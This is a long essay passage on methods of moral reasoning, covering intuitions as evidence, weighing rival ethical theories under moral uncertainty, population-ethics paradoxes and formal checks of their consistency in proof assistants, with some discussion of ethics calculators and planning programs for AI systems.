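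Trolley problems can tempt a theorist to add clauses that cover a single case. Powers counts 25 trolley cases in the index of one book by Frances Kamm. In Kamm's Tractor Case, a trolley and a tractor are heading for five people, and turning the trolley would kill one person whose body would stop the tractor. Powers suggests that it may be better for a theory about harming one to save many to be wrong about this case than to include a clause about tractors. The theory should be fitted mainly to cases that a simple rule can generate.

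The standard protection in statistics is to hold some data back. An official could judge 30 pairs of programmes, use 20 to adjust the framework, and see how well it predicts the other ten. Suppose a rule with one adjustable number, such as the power of the ministry's curve, matches 17 of the 20 and eight of the ten, while a rule with six exceptions matches all 20 but only six of the ten. The simpler rule looks better, though ten cases are too few to be sure, since coin tosses would match at least eight about 5% of the time. The perfect score on the first 20 is also suspicious, because if officials change their answers as often as the people who judged the controversial kidney comparisons, two or three of those 20 answers are probably ones they would not usually give.

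Powers doubts that holding cases back suits ethics. Nobody knows which cases to hold back, or whether there are enough good ones to spare, and a moral prediction can't be checked the way a weather forecast can. A shortage is less serious for a ministry, which can produce as many pairs as it likes by changing the numbers. Bias is a harder problem, because the held-back answers come from the same officials, so a framework that reflects their prejudices will predict those answers well.

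How closely a framework should fit the cases therefore depends on how often the judgements are wrong. According to *A summary of Nicholas Beckstead's writing on Bayesian ethics*, the philosopher Nick Beckstead thinks that the more biased we expect intuitions to be, the less a theory's fit with them should count. Williamson (2023), in *Heuristics*, compares misleading counterexamples to fool's gold. Weinberg (2016), in *Experimental Philosophy, Noisy Intuitions, and Messy Inferences*, argues that whether intuitions are good enough as evidence depends on what philosophers infer from them. If each judgement has an independent 90% chance of being right, 20 judgements are good evidence for a rule that fits most of them. But someone who rejects any rule after one counterexample would reject the correct rule 88% of the time.

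### Sweeney's ethics calculator

Sean Sweeney has described an "ethics calculator" in a series of online posts, hoping it could guide the decisions of a future artificial intelligence. It aims to maximise expected long-term value, which Sweeney defines roughly as the balance of positive over negative experiences, and it also counts violations of rights. The user breaks each option into items from a list of ways to create or destroy value. Arson, for example, involves destroying property and violating someone's property rights, and may involve pain or death. Each item has a weight. Each level of pain weighs ten times as much as the one below, and Sweeney tentatively gives a year at level 7 the same weight as a life, so a year at level 3 weighs a ten-thousandth of a life.

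A person's right to life has the weight

w = 1,000,000 × (1 − hc) / (1 + 9,999h)

where h is how far the person is already in harm's way and c is how far they are to blame for being there, both on a scale from 0 to 1. Someone who is perfectly safe has a weight of 1,000,000. Someone in the path of a trolley through no fault of their own has a weight of 100. The formula is extremely sensitive to small values of h. For a blameless person who is 1% in harm's way, the weight is about 9,900, a hundredth of what it is at zero. Yet Sweeney has not worked out how to assign h, so a user has no way to decide whether a worker on an unused side track is at 0 or 1%.

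Sweeney chose the relative weights by "feel" to match personal ethical intuitions, then also relied on intuition to judge the results, reporting nothing wildly counterintuitive in a very limited number of scenarios. Passing this check shows that one set of numbers can reproduce those judgements together, which is informative because many people's judgements contradict each other. But it is only weak evidence about new cases, and it doesn't show whether the intuitions are right. A commenter suggested comparing the weights with the damages that courts award for different harms. That would be a better test, since other people set those amounts without the calculator in mind. Sweeney had looked only at criminal sentences, and didn't expect the first version to agree with civil damages.

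Sweeney later found that a plain sum could conflict with moral intuitions. It could favour torturing one person if that brought enough happy people into existence, or killing one person rather than lightly pinching a vast number. Sweeney's solution was a second "conscience calculator" with lexical priority, so that no amount of lying or stealing outweighs a murder. Serious pain belongs with murder on the upper level, and minor pain belongs on the lower one. Because the boundary between serious and minor pain is uncertain, Sweeney suggests dividing the weight between the levels. If an hour of level-4 pain has a 1% chance of being serious, 1% of its weight goes to the upper level. This fixes the pinching case, but nothing on the lower level can outweigh even that 1%. Causing an hour of moderate pain therefore becomes worse than a lifetime of lies, which is just as counterintuitive.

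### Combining values that conflict

In *Resolving human values, completely and adequately*, Stuart Armstrong accepts that a person's values will contradict each other and asks how an AI could still combine them into one consistent utility function. He thinks elegant theories such as hedonistic utilitarianism leave out too much of what people value. He wants a result that covers all of a person's values, even if it is only "adequate". It must not lead to outcomes that are disastrous by the person's current values, and any strong value must have a strong influence unless the person's other values strongly oppose it.

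Armstrong's example is someone who likes bacon but wants to stay slim. Suppose the AI gives these values weights of 0.6 and 0.8. The combined utility function is then 0.6 times the score for bacon plus 0.8 times the score for slimness. People also have preferences about their preferences, such as thinking that short-term desires matter less. If this view has a weight of 0.5 and an endorsement of −0.4 towards the desire for bacon, it can lower that desire's weight by 0.5 × 0.4, or 0.2. Since values can refer to each other in circles, Armstrong considers them in every possible order, lets each adjust only those that come after it, and averages the results. The view about short-term desires comes before the desire for bacon in half the orders. Bacon's weight is 0.4 in those and 0.6 in the rest, so it averages 0.5.

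Some values don't exist until somebody asks about them. A person who has never thought about liposuction might oppose it if told that "lazy people can cheat" with it, but support it if told instead that "efficient people can optimise". Armstrong would average over the opinions the person could come to hold without being manipulated by the AI. That average depends on what counts as manipulation, and he calls defining this a critical problem he has yet to solve.

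Armstrong gives systematicity much less weight than it has in Beisbart and colleagues' examples. He treats a love of simple theories as one more preference to include, and warns that giving it too much weight risks losing important values. His approach protects the sensible judgement that the official dropped in the formal model, but it would equally protect a strongly held prejudice. It also suits some people badly. Someone convinced that total utilitarianism is right may strongly prefer a utility function that is 100% utilitarian to one that is 99.99%, because they object to compromise. Others would reject whatever the AI calculated, because they dislike being told what they want.

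Richard Ngo argues that there may be no theory that gives acceptable answers to every moral dilemma while also being simple, precise and free of arbitrary exceptions. He calls this moral indefinability. Most people think that killing children is terrible but that deciding not to have any is fine. They also think that human extinction would be terrible, even if it happened only because everyone stopped having children. The judgements about childlessness and extinction are each reasonable at their own scale, but it is hard to explain both with a single principle. A theorist could switch to a different set of principles once a certain number of lives are at stake, but any particular number would be arbitrary.

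Ngo's other reason is that many moral concepts have no exact boundaries. There may be no correct answer to whether a flat rock on stilts is a table, and the same may be true of whether a given state of mind is contentment. Some philosophers would appeal to what people would believe after ideal reflection. Ngo replies that there are many ways to idealise a person, which could lead to very different beliefs. One commenter thought this was less of a problem, since most people might be satisfied with any of the results.

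Ngo's conclusion is easy to accept if moral claims resemble tastes, because nobody expects a simple theory of exactly which foods a person enjoys. It is harder to accept if moral claims are facts, because a conflict between intuitions may then show only that some of them are mistaken. In either case, a health ministry can limit its framework to the budgets and population sizes it deals with, and make no claim about human extinction.

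### Whether intuitions are evidence

Richard Brandt objected that people's confidence in their moral beliefs is no reason to think the beliefs credible, and that making them coherent doesn't help if the result is a coherent fiction. Peter Singer makes a more specific objection, using a variant of the trolley problem. Most people who accept turning the trolley to save five people would refuse to save them by pushing a large man off a footbridge into its path. Joshua Greene and colleagues found in 2001 that cases like the footbridge produce more activity in parts of the brain associated with emotion than cases like turning the trolley. Singer argues that this reaction evolved because people could kill each other by hand for hundreds of thousands of years, while nobody could kill with a trolley until the past century or two. He thinks we should not rely on the reaction, because how long a method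 of killing has existed makes no moral difference.

This is a debunking argument, an attempt to discredit a belief by explaining where it came from. The brain scans alone cannot discredit a belief, because an emotional reaction can be accurate, as fear at the edge of a cliff usually is. Singer also needs the premise that the age of a method is morally irrelevant. Most people will accept this premise because it seems obviously true, so the argument also relies on an intuition.

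The principles that the debunkers would keep also rest on intuition. A utilitarian can explain the claim that a healthy year matters equally whoever gets it, and can draw out its consequences, but eventually has to appeal to its plausibility. Thomas Scanlon, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, describes reflective equilibrium as a "level playing field" for principles and judgements of every degree of generality. Debunkers can still argue that intuitions about general principles are more reliable than reactions to cases, but they would have to show it. Pointing to the evolutionary origin of those reactions isn't enough, since evolution presumably also shaped the belief that pain is bad.

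Supporters of reflective equilibrium can accept much of Singer's argument. They can treat the evolutionary explanation as a background theory and lower their confidence in the footbridge judgement, as they can when they learn that the order of the cases affects even professional philosophers' judgements. Singer complains that a method able to absorb any criticism in this way is "close to vacuous". Scanlon grants that the charge is largely correct, but points out that the method rules out declaring one class of judgements or principles justified in advance and exempting it from being weighed against the others.

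Some moral intuitions can be debunked without relying on a disputed premise. Suppose an official favours programme B after meeting its two patients, and another official with the same views on fairness favours A after meeting its ten. Both agree that having met a patient is no reason to fund that patient's treatment. The ministry can have each official judge the programmes again after meeting the other group, and give less weight to any judgement that changes.

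## Weighing rival ethical theories together

After checking theories against intuitions, an official may still find more than one defensible. Suppose the official thinks the ministry should add up either healthy years or their square roots, and is 60% confident in the square-root rule. Philosophers call this degree of confidence a credence. The simplest policy, My Favourite Theory, is to follow the theory with the highest credence, so the official would follow the square-root rule and fund B.

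Lloyd, in *The property rights approach to moral uncertainty*, describes a case in which this policy goes badly wrong. Ninety-eight theories, each with 1% credence, agree that one option is the best and another is the worst. A further theory, with 2% credence, reverses them. My Favourite Theory picks the option that is 98% likely to be the worst. Choosing the option most likely to be best avoids this, but it still ignores how much is at stake, as another of Lloyd's examples shows:

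| Option | Score on theory 1 (51% credence) | Score on theory 2 (49% credence) | Weighted average |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | 10 | −10 | 0.2 |
| Y | 9 | 9 | 9 |
| Z | −10 | 10 | −0.2 |

Both policies choose X, which has a 49% chance of being seriously wrong. Y is nearly the best option on either theory. The last column, which favours Y, gives each option's expected choiceworthiness:

EC(x) = P(T₁)c₁(x) + P(T₂)c₂(x) + … + P(Tₙ)cₙ(x)

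P(Tᵢ) is the credence in theory i, and cᵢ(x) is the choiceworthiness of option x according to that theory, meaning the strength of the moral reasons for choosing x.

MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord (2020), in *Moral Uncertainty*, argue that people should treat uncertainty about morality like any other uncertainty, even though moral truths may be necessary truths. The value of the thousandth digit of π is also a necessary truth, but someone who hasn't worked it out should still pay up to 10 cents for a bet that pays a dollar if the digit is 7. Brian Weatherson and Elizabeth Harman disagree, because they think what people ought to do depends on the true moral principles, whatever anyone believes about them. That may be right as a criterion of right action, but an official who doesn't know which principles are true can't use it to decide what to do.

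### What the formula needs

The formula needs a score from every theory, and the sizes of the gaps between those scores must be meaningful. *Moral Uncertainty* cites Kant's ethics as a theory that probably fails this condition. On Kant's view, murder is worse than lying, and lying is worse than failing to help someone in need, but there is no fact about which gap is larger. Leximin has the same problem, because it ranks the programmes without measuring how far apart they are. A theory that leaves two programmes unranked is even harder to include, because giving each programme a single score would rank them.

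The theories must also share a scale. The sum puts C 20 points ahead of B, while the square-root rule puts B 0.35 ahead of C. If q is the credence in the square-root rule, B overtakes C when 0.35q is more than 20(1 − q), which requires q to be above about 98%. An official who is 95% sure of the square-root rule would therefore have to fund C.

This happens only because the square-root scores are small numbers. Multiplying them all by 100 changes nothing in the theory, but B then overtakes C at 36%. Makins (2025) calls this the Scale Problem in *Suppositional Desires and Rational Choice Under Moral Uncertainty* and points out that the theories themselves don't determine how to match their scales.

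One response is to look for something the theories value equally. If a year for someone who would have 80 years counts the same under both rules, B overtakes C at 76%. If the rules are matched at 20 years instead, B overtakes C at 86%. Neither rule gives a reason to choose one matching point over the other, and utilitarian and Kantian theories may have no such point.

### Rescaling

Another response is to rescale the theories' scores to give each theory equal influence before weighting them by credence. In every version below, the credence at which B overtakes C is C's lead under the sum, divided by the total of the two leads.

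| Method | C's lead over B (sum) | B's lead over C (square root) | Credence in the square-root rule at which B overtakes C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw scores | 20 | 0.35 | 98% |
| Equal range (0 to 1) | 1 | 1 | 50% |
| Equal variance | 2.45 | 2.37 | 51% |
| Fixed sum (100 points each) | 13.3 | 3.3 | 80% |

An official who is 60% confident in the square-root rule should fund B under the range or variance method but C under the other two. A comes second under both theories but never wins, because on the 0-to-1 scale it scores only 0.5 and 0.28.

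Ted Lockhart proposed giving every theory the same range of scores in each choice. The method is easy to use, but adding an option that nobody wants can change its result. If the ministry is also allowed to fund nothing, which scores zero under both rules, the threshold rises from 50% to 78%.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Decision-Making Under Uncertainty* reports a more serious objection from Andrew Sepielli, that the method can recommend a series of choices that is worse on every theory than another available series. Suppose the official, still 60% confident in the square-root rule, must choose between A, B and C this year, and picks B. Next year the official can fund D, E or nothing. D gives an extra 0.1 healthy years to each of 200 people who would otherwise have 80, and E gives 2.25 years to a baby who would otherwise die at birth. Under the range method, the official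 picks D. B followed by D gains 60 years and 4.82 square-root points, but C followed by E would have gained 62.25 years and 4.85 points.

Using one range for all possible options would prevent this, but it is impossible for a theory whose scores have no upper limit. Owen Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord instead scale each theory's scores to have the same variance across all possible options. Variance measures how widely scores spread around their average. This method works for some theories with unlimited scores. The 51% in the table is based on only the three programmes. The full method must weight infinitely many possible options, and there may be no principled way to choose the weights.

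In *Fixed-Sum Choiceworthiness Distribution in Maximizing Expected Choiceworthiness*, Leicht (2023) gives each theory the same number of points to divide among the options, as in an election where voters can split their votes. The square-root rule gives B 35.3 points and C 31.9, while the sum gives C 40 and B 26.7, so the square-root rule has less influence. Leicht considers this an advantage, because a theory should matter less when the options differ little under it. But the shares depend on where the zero is set. If the sum counts everyone's healthy years instead of only the gains, all three programmes get almost exactly a third of the points, and B overtakes C at a credence of 0.4% in the square-root rule. Leicht thinks theories without a natural zero are rare, but the sum has two natural zeros, and they give opposite results.

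The official could assign credences to the rescaling methods too, but would then need a method for combining those. Weatherson thinks this regress is fatal to the project. Philip Trammell showed that, under fairly strong assumptions, the rankings converge as one goes up the levels.

### Voting

For theories that only rank options, *Moral Uncertainty* recommends a voting method called the Borda rule. An option gets no points from a theory that ranks it last, one point from a theory that ranks it second to last, and so on. The rule weights each theory's points by the credence in that theory and adds them up.

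In one of the book's cases, a judge is almost certain that a defendant is innocent, but a crowd will riot if he goes free. The judge has 35% credence in a theory that ranks conviction first, then a retrial, then acquittal. He has 34% credence in a second theory, which ranks them retrial, acquittal, conviction, and 31% in a third, which ranks them acquittal, retrial, conviction. The retrial scores 1.34, acquittal 0.96 and conviction 0.70. My Favourite Theory selects conviction, although the judge has 65% credence in theories that rank it last.

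Many voting theorists prefer methods based on head-to-head contests. The retrial would win those too, but MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord reject these methods because gaining confidence in a theory can make the result worse by that theory's own ranking. The Borda rule avoids this, but its result depends on how the options are divided up. With 55% credence in the sum and 45% in the square-root rule, C wins with 1.10 points and B comes last with 0.90. If someone adds a copy of B that both rules rank just below the original, B wins with 1.90 points to C's 1.65.

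In *Normative uncertainty and social choice*, Tarsney (2019) objects that the Borda rule seems to implicitly turn rankings into measurements. Giving one point per place treats the gaps between adjacent places as equal, which a theory like Kant's gives no reason to do.

### Bargaining and dividing resources

Lloyd considers a donor with 60% credence that global health charities are by far the best cause and 40% credence that charities for future generations are. Suppose that, on each theory, a dollar for the best cause is worth five dollars for the other. Expected choiceworthiness is then highest when the donor gives everything to global health, but Lloyd thinks a 60/40 split is more reasonable.

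Hilary Greaves and Cotton-Barratt explored a method that can produce this split, in which imaginary delegates for the theories bargain with each other. It applies the Nash rule to the delegates' gains over what would happen without a deal, after raising each gain to the power of the credence in that theory. It is natural to assume that, without a deal, either a lottery weighted by credence would decide the matter or each delegate would get their worst outcome. If each theory values every extra dollar as much as the last, both assumptions give a 60/40 split. But if the global health delegate values money by its square root, global health gets about 50% under the first assumption and 43% under the second. Because the delegates are imaginary, there is no fact about what would happen if their talks failed. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt tentatively prefer expected choiceworthiness to this method.

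Lloyd gives each delegate a share of the money proportional to credence and lets them trade. When someone is planning both a career and donations, for example, one delegate might give up money in return for more of the person's working hours. If the options can't be divided, as with the ministry's programmes, each delegate starts with a chance of making the decision. The official would then have a 60% chance of choosing B and a 40% chance of choosing C, unless the delegates agree on something else.

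The case for this approach depends heavily on the intuition that a 60/40 split is right. Lloyd admits that people also split their savings across whatever funds they are offered, which looks like a bias, but reports that the moral intuition holds up much better on reflection than that habit does. A defender of expected choiceworthiness can reply that the 40% given to future generations probably goes to the worse cause.

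### Fanaticism

When the scores have no limit, a theory with tiny credence can determine the choice, a problem philosophers call fanaticism. *Moral Uncertainty and the Problem of Fanaticism* (Szabo, Such and colleagues, 2023) describes a firefighting robot that can enter only one of two rooms. The right-hand room contains one person, who will die without help. The left-hand room has a 50% chance of containing four people. A utilitarian theory with 99% credence scores the left room −1 and the right −2. A deontological theory with 1% credence, which requires saving a person known to be in danger, scores the left room −10,000 and the right −1,000. The expected scores are −100.99 for the left and −11.98 for the right, so the robot enters the right-hand room, even though the theory with 99% credence scores the left room higher.

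Szabo and colleagues prove that this can happen however small the new theory's credence is. If a new theory has a credence of one in a thousand, and the existing theories score C at most 20 points above B, then B wins if the new theory scores it more than 19,980 points above C.

They propose two remedies. The first, a trimmed mean, discards the theories that give an option its highest and lowest scores, up to a set amount of credence at each end, and averages the rest. With the limit at 10%, the deontological theory is removed and the robot goes left. A theory with more credence than the limit can still dominate the average. The second remedy is to choose the option with the highest median score, weighted by credence. No theory with less than half the credence can then dominate, but if one has more than half, the others have no influence. In Lloyd's table, the median selects X, the same reckless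 option that My Favourite Theory selects. A modest trim is the better compromise because it would still select Y.

Rescaling also limits fanaticism, though not always by much. If every theory's scores run from 0 to 1, a theory with 1% credence can change the gap between two options by at most 0.01. The fixed-sum method limits fanaticism less. Leicht compares a world of a trillion people at wellbeing 100 with a world of a hundred people at 101. A theory that adds up wellbeing gives almost all its points to the first world, while one that averages wellbeing splits them 49.8 to 50.2. A credence of 0.5% in the adding theory is therefore enough for the first world to win.

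Makins proposes scoring an option by how much a person would desire it if a theory were true, rather than by how much value the theory assigns to it. The scores are then all on that person's scale, even for the Ten Commandments, which give no scores of their own. A theory that assigns an option enormous value need not produce an enormous desire for it. This approach works better for an individual than for a ministry, which would first have to decide whose desires to use.

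Other proposals apply to small probabilities of any kind. One is to ignore them, but this has the same problems that thresholds cause for absolute bans. Another is to put an upper limit on moral value, but saving a life seems no less important because someone has already saved many others. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also gives an argument for accepting some fanaticism. One plan is certain to benefit one of a million people, picked at random. A second plan has a one-in-a-million chance of giving all of them a slightly larger benefit. Each person has the same chance of benefiting under either plan and would gain more from the second, so the second seems better, even though it will almost certainly help nobody.

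### A planning algorithm for several theories

*Uncertain Machine Ethics Planning* (Kolker, Fraga Pereira and colleagues, 2025) describes a program that combines theories without credences or a shared scale. Users rank the theories, with ties allowed. The program compares plans, which may involve many steps and uncertain outcomes, by checking whether each possible outcome would give grounds for regret. It counts an objection to an outcome if, by a theory's standards, another plan could have turned out better and was also expected to do better. The objection is dropped if a higher-ranked theory favours the original plan. The program then multiplies the number of objections to each outcome by the outcome's probability, adds the results for each plan, and picks the plan with the lowest total.

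Kolker and colleagues tested the program on the case of Hal, a diabetic who has lost his insulin and could steal some from his neighbour Carla, who may need it herself. When a theory that counts only Hal's wellbeing ranked equally with one that counts only Carla's, the program selected stealing, with a score of 0.109. Adding an equally ranked absolute ban on stealing raised the score to 0.237 but didn't change the plan. When the theory that counts only Carla's wellbeing ranked first, the program selected a plan in which Hal waits at home.

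The program took less than a tenth of a second on these cases, but its designers expect the running time to grow exponentially and recommend it only for small problems that need close ethical scrutiny. Counting objections also makes the result depend on how users divide the theories. If they enter two nearly identical theories at the same rank, the program counts most of the same objections twice and has no credences to correct for this.

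## Testing whether the principles are consistent

Principles that a ministry takes from moral theories, surveys and its officials' intuitions may conflict. To test them, the ministry can write each one as a condition on the ranking and look for a case where the conditions give contradictory answers. Failing to find one proves little, since there are infinitely many cases. The ministry can prove that the conditions never conflict by finding a single ranking that satisfies all of them. Logicians call such a ranking a model.

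Suppose an official accepts the square-root rule and two other principles. The larger total gain should come first when patients are equally badly off, and the worse-off patients should come first when total gains are equal. A search soon finds a case where the square-root rule conflicts with the first of these principles. Take patients who would each have 20 healthy years. Giving one of them ten more years adds 1.005 to the square-root score, while giving five of them 1.9 more years each adds 1.038, so the rule favours the second option even though its total gain is only 9.5 years. If the official gives up the square-root rule, the other two principles are consistent, because ranking programmes by total gain and breaking ties in favour of the worse off satisfies both.

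The same kind of test works on rules that permit or forbid actions. In *Formalisation and Evaluation of Properties for Consequentialist Machine Ethics*, Limarga, Song and colleagues stated five principles formally and checked each against 15 properties. Only their utilitarian principle always permits at least one option, as Brown's ban on moral dilemmas requires. Their principle of harm avoidance forbids any plan that results in a harm another plan would have prevented. In their example, a robot in a burning building can evacuate the staff first, which lets the fire damage the building, or put out the fire first, which lets people get injured. If injury and damage both count as harms, the principle forbids every plan.

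### The mere addition paradox

Tests of this kind have caused the most trouble in population ethics, which ranks outcomes where different numbers of people exist. A ministry that funds fertility treatment has to compare such outcomes, because its choices affect how many people are born.

In 1984 Derek Parfit set out a paradox about three populations. In this version, a wellbeing of zero means a life that is neither good nor bad for the person living it.

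| Population | People and their wellbeing | Total | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100 at 80 | 8,000 | 80 |
| A+ | 100 at 80, 100 at 40 | 12,000 | 60 |
| B | 200 at 62 | 12,400 | 62 |

A+ seems at least as good as A, because it only adds people whose lives are worth living. B seems better than A+, because it has the same number of people, higher total welfare and no inequality. But A seems better than B, because everyone in A has a much better life. If the ranking is transitive, the first two judgements imply that B is better than A, which contradicts the third.

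Someone could accept that B is better than A, but the same argument then applies to B. If each round doubles the population and lowers wellbeing by a fixed proportion, 18 rounds lead to about 26 million people with a wellbeing of 0.8 each. The argument ends in what Parfit called the repugnant conclusion, which is that however large and happy a population is, a big enough population of people whose lives are barely worth living would be better.

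Ranking populations by total wellbeing leads directly to the repugnant conclusion. *How to Avoid Both the Repugnant and Sadistic Conclusions* (Sakamoto, 2022) gives an example in which 101 people with wellbeing of 1 rank above ten people with wellbeing of 10, because the totals are 101 and 100. Ranking by average wellbeing avoids this but has another unwelcome result. Adding 100 people at 1 to the original ten lowers the average to 1.8, while adding one person at −1 lowers it only to 9. Ranking by the average therefore favours adding one life that is bad for the person living it over adding 100 that are worth living. The philosopher Gustaf Arrhenius named this the sadistic conclusion.

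### Arrhenius's second theorem

Arrhenius has also published six impossibility theorems, which are meant to show that every possible ranking of populations has some such defect. Thomas, in *Reconstructing Arrhenius's Impossibility Theorems*, gives short versions of the proofs. The second theorem is the easiest to follow, and has three conditions besides transitivity:

- Egalitarian dominance: if two populations are the same size and perfectly equal, the one with the higher wellbeing is better.
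- Dominance addition: if everyone in a perfectly equal population becomes better off by the same amount, and any number of people with lives worth living join them, the result is at least as good as before.
- Inequality aversion: take any high, middle and low level of wellbeing, and any number of people at the high level. If enough other people are at the low level, it would be at least as good for everyone to be at the middle level.

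Now start with 1,000 people at an excellent level, 100, and let levels 1, 2 and 3 be lives barely worth living.

1. Raise the 1,000 people to 101 and add C people at 1. By dominance addition, this is at least as good.
2. Put everyone at 2. By inequality aversion, this is at least as good again if C is large enough.
3. Put everyone at 3. By egalitarian dominance, this is better.

By transitivity, 1,000 + C people at wellbeing 3 are better than 1,000 people at wellbeing 100, which is the repugnant conclusion. If populations are ranked by total wellbeing, C has to be at least 99,000. Other rankings may need a different number, but the proof works whatever that number is.

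Arrhenius usually states dominance addition more cautiously, requiring only that the enlarged population is not worse. The difference matters if some populations are incomparable, because "not worse" then doesn't imply "at least as good". Thomas shows that the weaker condition still rules out ranking the 1,000 excellent lives at least as high as the huge population.

### Small steps in wellbeing

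Inequality aversion is a strong claim, because it implies that enough tiny gains can make up for any number of huge losses. Arrhenius supports it with a weaker condition, non-elitism. Under this condition, if one person drops by a single level, raising enough worse-off people to that person's new level can always compensate. This is hard to deny when the levels are very close together. Thomas compares the gap to the wellbeing someone gets from one gram of chocolate. Applying non-elitism many times then gives inequality aversion.

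This argument assumes that a finite number of small steps leads from an excellent life to a barely good one, an assumption known as finite fine-grainedness. An example from the philosopher Roger Crisp casts doubt on it. A soul waiting to be born can choose the 77-year life of the composer Joseph Haydn or the life of an oyster, which has only mild pleasure but can last as long as the soul likes. Each extra day seems to make the oyster's life slightly better, yet many people think it would never be as good as Haydn's.

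Someone who agrees can give each life two scores, one for higher goods such as autonomy and love and one for simple pleasures. They then add each score across people and compare the totals for pleasure only when the totals for higher goods are tied. This ranking violates inequality aversion, because no number of slightly happier oysters can compensate for the loss of Haydn's higher goods. But it satisfies non-elitism, because a small step never changes the amount of higher goods. It also satisfies every condition of Arrhenius's sixth theorem, so those conditions are consistent unless one adds finite fine-grainedness.

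One reply replaces small steps in wellbeing with small steps in risk. Suppose a person with autonomy faces an extra one-in-a-billion chance of losing it. Surely enough benefits to other people could compensate for that. After a billion such steps the loss is certain, and if the ranking of gambles is transitive, the benefits together compensate for it. The impossibility then follows without any assumption about how finely wellbeing divides. Someone who ignores all risks below a threshold can still reject this argument, but they have to say that no benefit could outweigh the single step that crosses the threshold.

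The sixth theorem also had a mistake in its proof, which Thomas found. Arrhenius claimed to prove that there is one background population for which, given any number of terrible lives and any number of excellent lives, adding the terrible lives along with enough barely good ones is better than adding the excellent lives. The proof can be repaired only if the background population is allowed to vary with how many terrible lives there are and how bad they are. The corrected result differs from the original much as "everyone has a mother" differs from "one woman is everyone's mother". Thomas considers the corrected result not much less repugnant, but admits that the difference is hard to understand.

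### Showing that a list is consistent

Sakamoto's paper contains both an impossibility and a model. The impossibility is that no ranking can avoid the repugnant and sadistic conclusions while also satisfying four other conditions. One of the four says that if a person with zero wellbeing joins a population of people with good lives, some improvement in the others' lives can make up for it. Without that condition, Sakamoto can construct a ranking that avoids both conclusions and satisfies the usual requirements of equity, efficiency and continuity. A simple version gives a population the score

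1 − e^(−T) + G

where T is total wellbeing and G is the geometric mean of everyone's wellbeing, or zero if anyone's wellbeing is zero or below.

The part of the score that depends on the total can never exceed 1, so extra people cannot make up for a large fall in quality. Ten people at 10 score about 11, and 101 people at 1 score about 2. But if ten people have a wellbeing of a million each and an eleventh has zero, the score is only 1, so this population ranks below the 101 people whose lives are barely worth living. The ranking proves that the conditions are consistent, but few people would want to use it, and Sakamoto doesn't regard it as an acceptable solution.

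### Arrow's theorem

Conditions on how to combine several people's rankings can also conflict. Arrow's theorem shows that, with three or more options, a rule that respects unanimity and ranks each pair of options separately must have a dictator. Liang's *A Formalization of Arrow's Impossibility Theorem* gives a proof in Lean, a proof assistant.

1. If all members prefer A to B, the board must prefer A. Now switch the members one at a time to preferring B. When all have switched, the board must prefer B, so at some point one member's switch ends its preference for A. Call her Ann.
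2. Suppose everyone who switched before Ann ranks the programmes B, C, A, while Ann and everyone after her rank them A, B, C. The board prefers A to B, because Ann has not switched yet, and B to C, because everyone does. So it prefers A to C.
3. Now take any rankings in which Ann prefers B to C. Keep each member's order of B and C, but move A to the bottom for those before Ann, to the top for those after her, and between B and C for Ann herself. The board now ranks B at least as high as A, because Ann has switched. It still prefers A to C, because each member orders those two as in step 2. So it prefers B to C.
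4. Moving A cannot change how the board ranks B against C. The board therefore prefers B to C whenever Ann does, whatever the others think.

Similar steps show that Ann gets her way on every pair, so she is a dictator. Writing the proof in Lean forces us to address details that are easy to skip. For example, when Ann switches, the board may become indifferent between A and B instead of preferring B, though Step 3 works in either case.

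### Checking the mere addition paradox in Isabelle

Parent and Benzmüller (2024), in *Conditional normative reasoning as a fragment of HOL*, used another proof assistant, Isabelle, to examine Parfit's three judgements. They start with a set of possible worlds and a relation "at least as good as" between them. Each population corresponds to the worlds in which it exists. They then define comparisons between populations in terms of what is permitted:

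- A is at least as good as B if A is permitted when the choice is between A and B. This means that at least one of the best worlds containing A or B contains A.
- A is better than B if B is also forbidden in that choice, so that none of those best worlds contains B.

"Best" can mean either "at least as good as every alternative" or "not worse than any alternative". Parent and Benzmüller tried both definitions, as well as a rule by the philosopher David Lewis that works even if no world is best.

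Isabelle's Sledgehammer tool searches for proofs, and its Nitpick tool searches for counterexamples and models. Isabelle solved 82 problems in the file for the underlying logic, which doesn't include the population case, in 1 minute 50 seconds on a computer with 8 GB of memory. For the paradox, Sledgehammer proved that the three judgements are inconsistent if the relation between worlds is transitive and complete. When Parent and Benzmüller dropped transitivity, Nitpick found a model with three worlds.

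Larry Temkin and others have proposed giving up transitivity to escape the repugnant conclusion, which many philosophers consider too drastic. Parent and Benzmüller therefore tested some weaker conditions:

| Condition on the relation between worlds | Are the three judgements consistent? |
|---|---|
| Transitive and complete | No |
| Interval order: "equally good" may fail to be transitive, but only as it would if small differences went unnoticed | No |
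| Quasi-transitive: "better than" is transitive, but "equally good" need not be | Yes, unless "best" means "worse than no alternative" and there are finitely many worlds |
| Acyclic: "better than" never goes in a circle | Yes |

In their written summary, they overlook the exception for quasi-transitivity and recommend it under every definition of "best". Isabelle could not detect this error because it checks only the proofs.

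Quasi-transitivity also helps only because a single population can exist in several worlds. If A, A+ and B are each one outcome, the contradiction returns. A is better than B and B is better than A+, so A must be better than A+, but A+ was supposed to be at least as good as A. Treating each population as one outcome seems more natural, since the paradox is supposed to compare populations with everything else equal.

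Acyclicity still holds on that reading. A is better than B, B is better than A+, and A and A+ are equally good. But a ministry that starts with A could exchange it for A+ at no loss, then exchange A+ for B as an improvement, and end up with B, which is worse than A.

Nitpick's three-world model also includes a world where A and A+ both exist, which is impossible if each is meant to be the whole population. The formal judgements don't rule this out. That omission is harmless here, because the three separate outcomes just described are also a model, but in another argument it could have changed the answer.

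### Utility and additive scores in Lean

A formal statement can also completely fail to express what was intended. *From Axioms to Algorithms* (Li, 2025) formalised von Neumann and Morgenstern's utility theorem in Lean. Its continuity axiom requires that, for any lotteries p, q and r where p ≿ q ≿ r and p is strictly better than r, some mixture of p and r is strictly better than q.

The axiom can conflict with the independence axiom when p and q are the same. Suppose Ann prefers 40 healthy years to ten, and let p and q both be 40 years for certain and r be ten. The axiom then requires some gamble between 40 years and ten to be better than a certain 40, but the independence axiom implies that every such gamble is worse. Nobody who prefers one lottery to another can satisfy both axioms, so the theorem as printed applies only to people who are indifferent between all lotteries. A proof assistant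 would not detect this, because a proof from these axioms can still be valid. The usual axiom avoids the problem by requiring p to be strictly better than q, and q strictly better than r.

More recent work in Lean concerns scores that add up points for each criterion. Suppose an official ranks nine kinds of programme from 1, the worst, to 9, the best:

| | Mild illness | Serious illness | Severe illness |
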